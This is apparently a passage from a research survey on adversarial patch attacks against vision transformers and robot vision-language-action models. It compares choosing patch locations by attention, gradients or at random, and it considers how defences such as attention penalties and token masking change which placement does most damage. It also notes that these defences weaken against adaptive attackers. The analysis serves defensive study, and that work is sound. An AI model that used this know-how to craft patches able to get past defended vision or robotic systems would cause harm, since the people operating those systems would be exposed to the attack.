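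The experiments support the claim better. Nafez and colleagues trained models on attacked images, with and without a penalty that encouraged spread-out attention in the last layer. On four datasets, the penalty raised AUROC for detecting anomalies under attack by 8 to 11 percentage points and lowered it on clean images by 1 to 3. A penalty five times as strong made the clean results much worse and removed most of the benefit on some datasets. These attacks could change every pixel, but only by up to 8/255, so they don't show whether spread-out attention would help against an unrestricted patch, or which patch an attacker should choose.

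### Ranking locations on a defended model

The location that does most damage to an undefended model may be the one that a defence removes first. If V is the accuracy an attack destroys at a location, and d is the probability that a defence finds and neutralises the patch there, the remaining damage is about

$$V_{\mathrm{defended}}=(1-d)\,V$$

In the Patch-Fool experiment, perturbing one patch chosen by attention lowered DeiT-S's accuracy by about 73.5 percentage points, and perturbing a random patch lowered it by about 72.4. If a defence neutralised 80% of the patches chosen by attention and 79.7% of the random ones, both attacks would do about the same damage. If it neutralised a smaller share of the random patches, random selection would be the stronger attack. This calculation assumes that the defence is equally likely to detect a patch on easy and hard images.

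It isn't obvious which patches a defence would find more often. Choosing a low-attention location doesn't guarantee that an attention-based defence will miss the patch, because a patch that starts with little attention can attract a lot once the attacker has optimised it, as in the *DRIFT* experiment.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that location affects detection. They moved patches to 50 positions and grouped the results by distance from the robot. For one attack on π0, AUROC on one set of tasks was 0.939 for patches close to the robot and 0.989 for those far away. On OpenVLA, detection was nearly perfect at every distance on three of the four sets of tasks. But they didn't report how much damage the patches did at each position, and they didn't choose the positions by attention or gradients.

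None of these defence studies repeats the comparison of attention, gradients and random choice on a defended model. That would require separate tests with each defence. The attacker would also need to optimise the patch with the defence in place, because both *STRAP-ViT* and the token masking by Zhang and colleagues were weaker against attackers who took them into account. The three selection methods could also differ more on defended models.
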